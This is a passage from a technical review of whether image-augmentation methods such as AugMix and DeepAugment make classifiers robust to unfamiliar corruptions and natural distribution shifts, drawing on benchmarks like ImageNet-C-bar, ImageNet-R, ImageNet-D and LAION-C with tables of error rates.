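Suppose the layer had only two outputs and motion blur changed them by (4, 0) on average. An augmentation produces three transformations, with effects (0, 5), (−3, 0) and (4, 1). The nearest to the blur's effect is (4, 1), so the MSD is 1. The average of the three is (0.33, 2), which is 4.2 from the blur's effect, so a comparison of averages would miss the resemblance.

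The minimum makes sense because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it.

They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance was associated with a lower error, with rank correlations above 0.6. The relation was weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

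A further experiment gives better evidence that similarity between the augmentations and the test corruptions affects accuracy. Limiting AugMix to the transformations most similar to the test corruptions raised accuracy by about one point, while limiting it to the least similar lowered accuracy by about five. *Control+Shift (2024)*, which generates test images at controlled distances from the training images, offers a compatible explanation. Random image operations often helped there, possibly because they brought the training images closer to the test images.

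### Ten dissimilar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues next built a test set, ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They adapted 30 image filters and noise patterns, and generated many candidate sets of ten that were as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. From these they picked the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. These include checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves, several unusual kinds of noise, and the distortion of light passing through rippling water. They fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed.

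The table shows average error for a ResNet-50, and the gain over ordinary training on each set.

| Training (Mintun and colleagues) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
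| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training, 3x3 | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmented network did worse on the new set than on ImageNet-C, by between 0.7 points (AutoAugment) and 7.3 points (Patch Gaussian, and DeepAugment with AugMix). Although those last two lost the same amount, DeepAugment with AugMix kept more than half of its gain over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. Methods that make many kinds of change generally kept more of their gain than those that only add noise. Training on stylized images kept a third of its gain, although the images look nothing like any of the test corruptions.

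Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from extra data. Three of them did better on the new set than on ImageNet-C, so the new set is not simply harder.

The averages still depend heavily on which corruptions the set contains. Every augmentation reduced the error on blue noise, which looks rather like impulse noise even though it scores as dissimilar on the distance measure. With blue noise and the checkerboard excluded, the average error was 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, barely below the 57.4% for ordinary training. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about two on one type of sparkles.

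An augmentation can also increase a model's error on an unfamiliar corruption. On the CIFAR-10 version of the test, Patch Gaussian raised the error on chromatic aberration, a misalignment of the colour channels, from 43% to 60%.

Mintun and colleagues recommend developing a method on one group of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar group, much as researchers keep separate images for development and testing. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve as the test group. ImageNet-C-bar would not suit every method either. It includes single-frequency noise, which would give AFA an advantage because AFA trains on images with a single added wave.

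### Renditions and real blur

Checkerboards and sparkles are as artificial as the original corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues instead tested augmentations on images that had not been altered by software. Besides ImageNet-R, they collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 unless it names another network. The second column covers ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, and the fourth gives the average error rate across the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C.

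| Training (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 8.9% | 58.5% | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
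| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 74% | 71.6% |
| Ten times as many labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% | 59% | 54.8% |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on renditions by almost 11 points. Its error on ordinary photographs was slightly higher than with standard training, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. Speckle noise helped much less, as one would expect if renditions differ from photographs mainly in texture and style.

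The methods rank in much the same order on real blur as on simulated blur, but the gains are much smaller. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered error by 20 points on simulated blur and 7 on real blur. A larger network with no special augmentation did about as well on real blur as DeepAugment alone.

### Storefronts and clothing

The same methods helped little when the place or viewpoint changed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to sort storefronts from Google Street View into 20 types of business, using photographs taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. They tested them on photographs from earlier years, from an older camera and from France. For clothing, they trained on pictures with a fixed size, viewpoint, zoom and degree of occlusion (how much of the garment is hidden), then changed one of these at a time. The storefront columns show error, where lower is better, and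 the clothing columns show mean average precision, where higher is better.

| Training (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Storefronts, familiar | Storefronts, France | Clothing, familiar | Clothing, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 56.7% | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 57.4% | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 29.9% | 59.3% | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% | 79.7 | 56.3 |
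| AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% | 80.4 | 57.3 |

Error roughly doubled on storefronts in France with every method. Training with stylized images or DeepAugment raised that error two to three points above ordinary training, but it raised error on familiar storefronts by about as much, so the harm is not specific to France. Perhaps both methods damage small but useful details, such as the lettering on signs. The older camera and earlier years hardly changed any network's error.

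On clothing, the augmentations improved results by up to about two points on changed pictures but by slightly more on familiar ones, so the gap did not close. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that existing augmentations may not vary high-level properties such as the architecture of a street.

### Does synthetic robustness predict natural robustness?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts, which are made by altering existing images, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts, where the test images are unmodified.

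Their argument depends on how one measures robustness. Suppose one network falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but the first loses less. Taori and colleagues therefore define the effective robustness of a network f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies on the standard and shifted tests. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from the standard accuracy, based on 78 networks with no special robustness training. If networks with 77% standard accuracy normally reach 65% on the shifted test, an augmented network with exactly those two scores has an effective robustness of zero, even if it beats the network it started from. A useful method must also raise acc₂ itself, since a network can gain effective robustness merely by getting worse on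 the standard test.

The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. A network's standard accuracy predicted its accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 and very well on ObjectNet. Networks trained with most robustness methods still scored about as predicted. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, which exceeded the prediction by only one or two points. Adversarially trained networks exceeded it on neighbouring video frames, but on one of the two video sets they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50s.

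Hendrycks and colleagues present their results on renditions and blurry photographs as evidence against this conclusion. Those results do refute the claim that augmentation cannot help with natural shifts. But Taori and colleagues wrote only that current methods "often" fail, and they noted exceptions. The results on storefronts and clothing are consistent with this, as are those on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A was 2.2% after ordinary training and between 2.0% and 3.9% after training with stylized images, AugMix, DeepAugment, or both AugMix and DeepAugment. Training with ten times as much labelled data raised it to 11.4%.

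Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree because they used different test sets. Gains should carry over only to natural changes that resemble the synthetic ones. This explanation fits the evidence well. Real blur resembles simulated blur, and renditions replace natural textures, as several augmentations do. A new country or camera angle is unlike any of the filters, noise or colour changes.

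### Objects in unlikely settings

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests another change that these augmentations do not imitate. It contains 4,835 pictures, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. It includes only pictures that four existing models all misclassified, and people then checked the labels.

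| Training (Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-50) | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-D accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 10.2% |
| Stylized images | 78.5 | 8.8% |
| AugMix | 74.7 | 8.8% |
| Adversarial noise training | 76.7 | 10.1% |
| DeepAugment | 70.3 | 9.4% |

All four methods improved the mCE, but none improved accuracy on ImageNet-D. The small differences in their ImageNet-D accuracy mean little, because one of the four models used to select its images was a ResNet-50, so similar networks were bound to score close to zero. Still, a method that greatly helped with unusual settings should have shown some gain.

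Training on similar images did help. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on data that included generated pictures that the selection models had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D and from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet, which contains real photographs.

### LAION-C and models trained on web images

Resemblance between training and test images matters even more for models trained on huge collections from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures lowered a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, while DeepAugment with AugMix lowered it only to 47.9%. But Instagram contains many drawings and other renditions, so the pretrained network may already have been trained on images like those in ImageNet-R.

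Li and colleagues make the same point about ImageNet-C and built LAION-C in response. Its name comes from LAION, a very large public collection of web images, and its six distortions should be rare even there:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and misaligns the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
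- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes on small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion in LAION-C has five intensity levels, and the task is to choose among 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. LAION's images are much closer to ImageNet-C than to LAION-C, with Fréchet inception distances of about 40 and about 70 respectively.

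Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. Participants viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on a class. The most accurate model was a version of EVA, a very large vision transformer.

| Accuracy (Li and colleagues) | EVA | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
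| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| All six | 67.5% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

EVA scored higher overall than the best person, with most of its lead coming from pictures with covered objects or uneven brightness. People and models tended to make different mistakes. When stickers covered the object, some models probably relied on the visible background, since the strongest version hides more than 90% of the object. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models since superseded, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

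Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer on the six distortions to check that the distorted images were still recognisable in principle. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The scores on distorted images are upper limits rather than fair measures of robustness, because the model was trained on the same distortions used in the test.

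On LAION-C, some large models perform well on changes that were probably absent from their training data. These results don't show how much augmentation contributed, because the models also differ in size, design and data. ImageNet-C still has some use, since the two tests ranked 40 models that did well on ImageNet-C in fairly similar order.

Some evidence also suggests that training on web images does not make ImageNet-C easy. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models (2024)* tested CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, without further training on ImageNet. CLIP was less robust than comparable standard models on ImageNet-C and on stylized images, and the paper suggests that such images may have been missing from its training data. Web collections surely contain some blurry and noisy pictures, but perhaps too few, or too mildly damaged, to protect every model.

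### Infrared images of tissue

In scientific images, the cue that an augmentation disturbs may be the one that matters. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s to find tumours in prostate tissue from 14 patients. Some networks received ten-channel infrared images, which record the tissue's chemical make-up, while others received colour images of the same samples after staining. Accuracy on new patients was 76.4% with infrared images and 83.9% with stained images, even though the infrared images contain more information.

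The infrared networks relied almost entirely on the relative strength of the ten channels (the spectrum). When Oh and colleagues removed all spatial detail by averaging and retrained the networks, accuracy fell by less than half a point with infrared images but by more than 20 points with stained ones.

Standard remedies helped only a little. Random changes to individual channels raised accuracy to 79.7%, Cutout to 78.4% and Mixup to 78.2%, all below the result with stained images. These differences are uncertain because the dataset is small. Oh and colleagues explain that the spectrum is partly a sign of disease, so training a network to rely on it less can remove useful information along with misleading patterns. Consistent with this, stronger channel changes made results worse. Combining the infrared images with computer-generated stained versions worked best, at 84.7%.

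The study did not include stylization, DeepAugment or PRIME, but the same reasoning suggests caution with them. Stylization deliberately makes colour and texture unreliable, and much of the diagnosis in these images depends on the equivalent of colour. Noise training also seems a poor fit, because it discourages networks from using fine detail, and the infrared networks already used too little of it.

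### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Most developers now fine-tune a pretrained model for their own task, and only part of the robustness gained in pretraining survives. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) reused ResNet-50s that had been trained on ImageNet with adversarial noise training (ANT) or with DeepAugment and AugMix for other tasks.

They first froze the pretrained layers and trained only the new ones. In object detection, noise cut the score by 36% with an ordinary ResNet-50, 22% with the ANT network and 16% with the DeepAugment and AugMix network. In segmentation, the same three networks lost 49%, 18% and 20%. Swin-Tiny, a transformer of similar size trained without any of these augmentations, lost 18% in detection and 14% in segmentation.

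When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned all the layers, the augmented networks remained more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 in detection and segmentation, but the Swin did best. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust of all. Fine-tuning probably overwrites some of the features that augmentation produced, but it leaves the network's architecture unchanged.

One solution is to augment during fine-tuning as well, which worked for the pretrained transformers in studies by Siedel and colleagues and by Wiemann and colleagues. Yamada and Otani warn that simply adding such augmentations can lower accuracy in detection and segmentation, which are more complex tasks than classification.

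Evidence for models trained on web images is thinner. *Interpreting CLIP (2023)* reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet reduces CLIP's robustness to other versions of ImageNet, though much of it remains. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters (2025)* describes a remedy that needs no altered images, which is to average the weights before and after fine-tuning:

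θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after, with α between 0 and 1.

This gave CLIP a good balance between accuracy on the new task and accuracy under distribution shift.

*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think (2023)* concludes, however, that pretrained models may still need fine-tuning data that covers the changes they will meet, which augmentation tries to supply. In the paper, models pretrained on ImageNet generally handled noisy and low-resolution images better than CLIP after both had adapted to the task.

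*Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models (2023)* offers more direct support. It trains a smaller network to imitate CLIP on images altered to be difficult, and this further improved the robustness of a transformer pretrained on about 14 million images. The gain is not due to the altered images alone, since the network also learns from CLIP. Few studies seem to have tested whether stylized images, DeepAugment or PRIME would add much when developers fine-tune a web-scale model.
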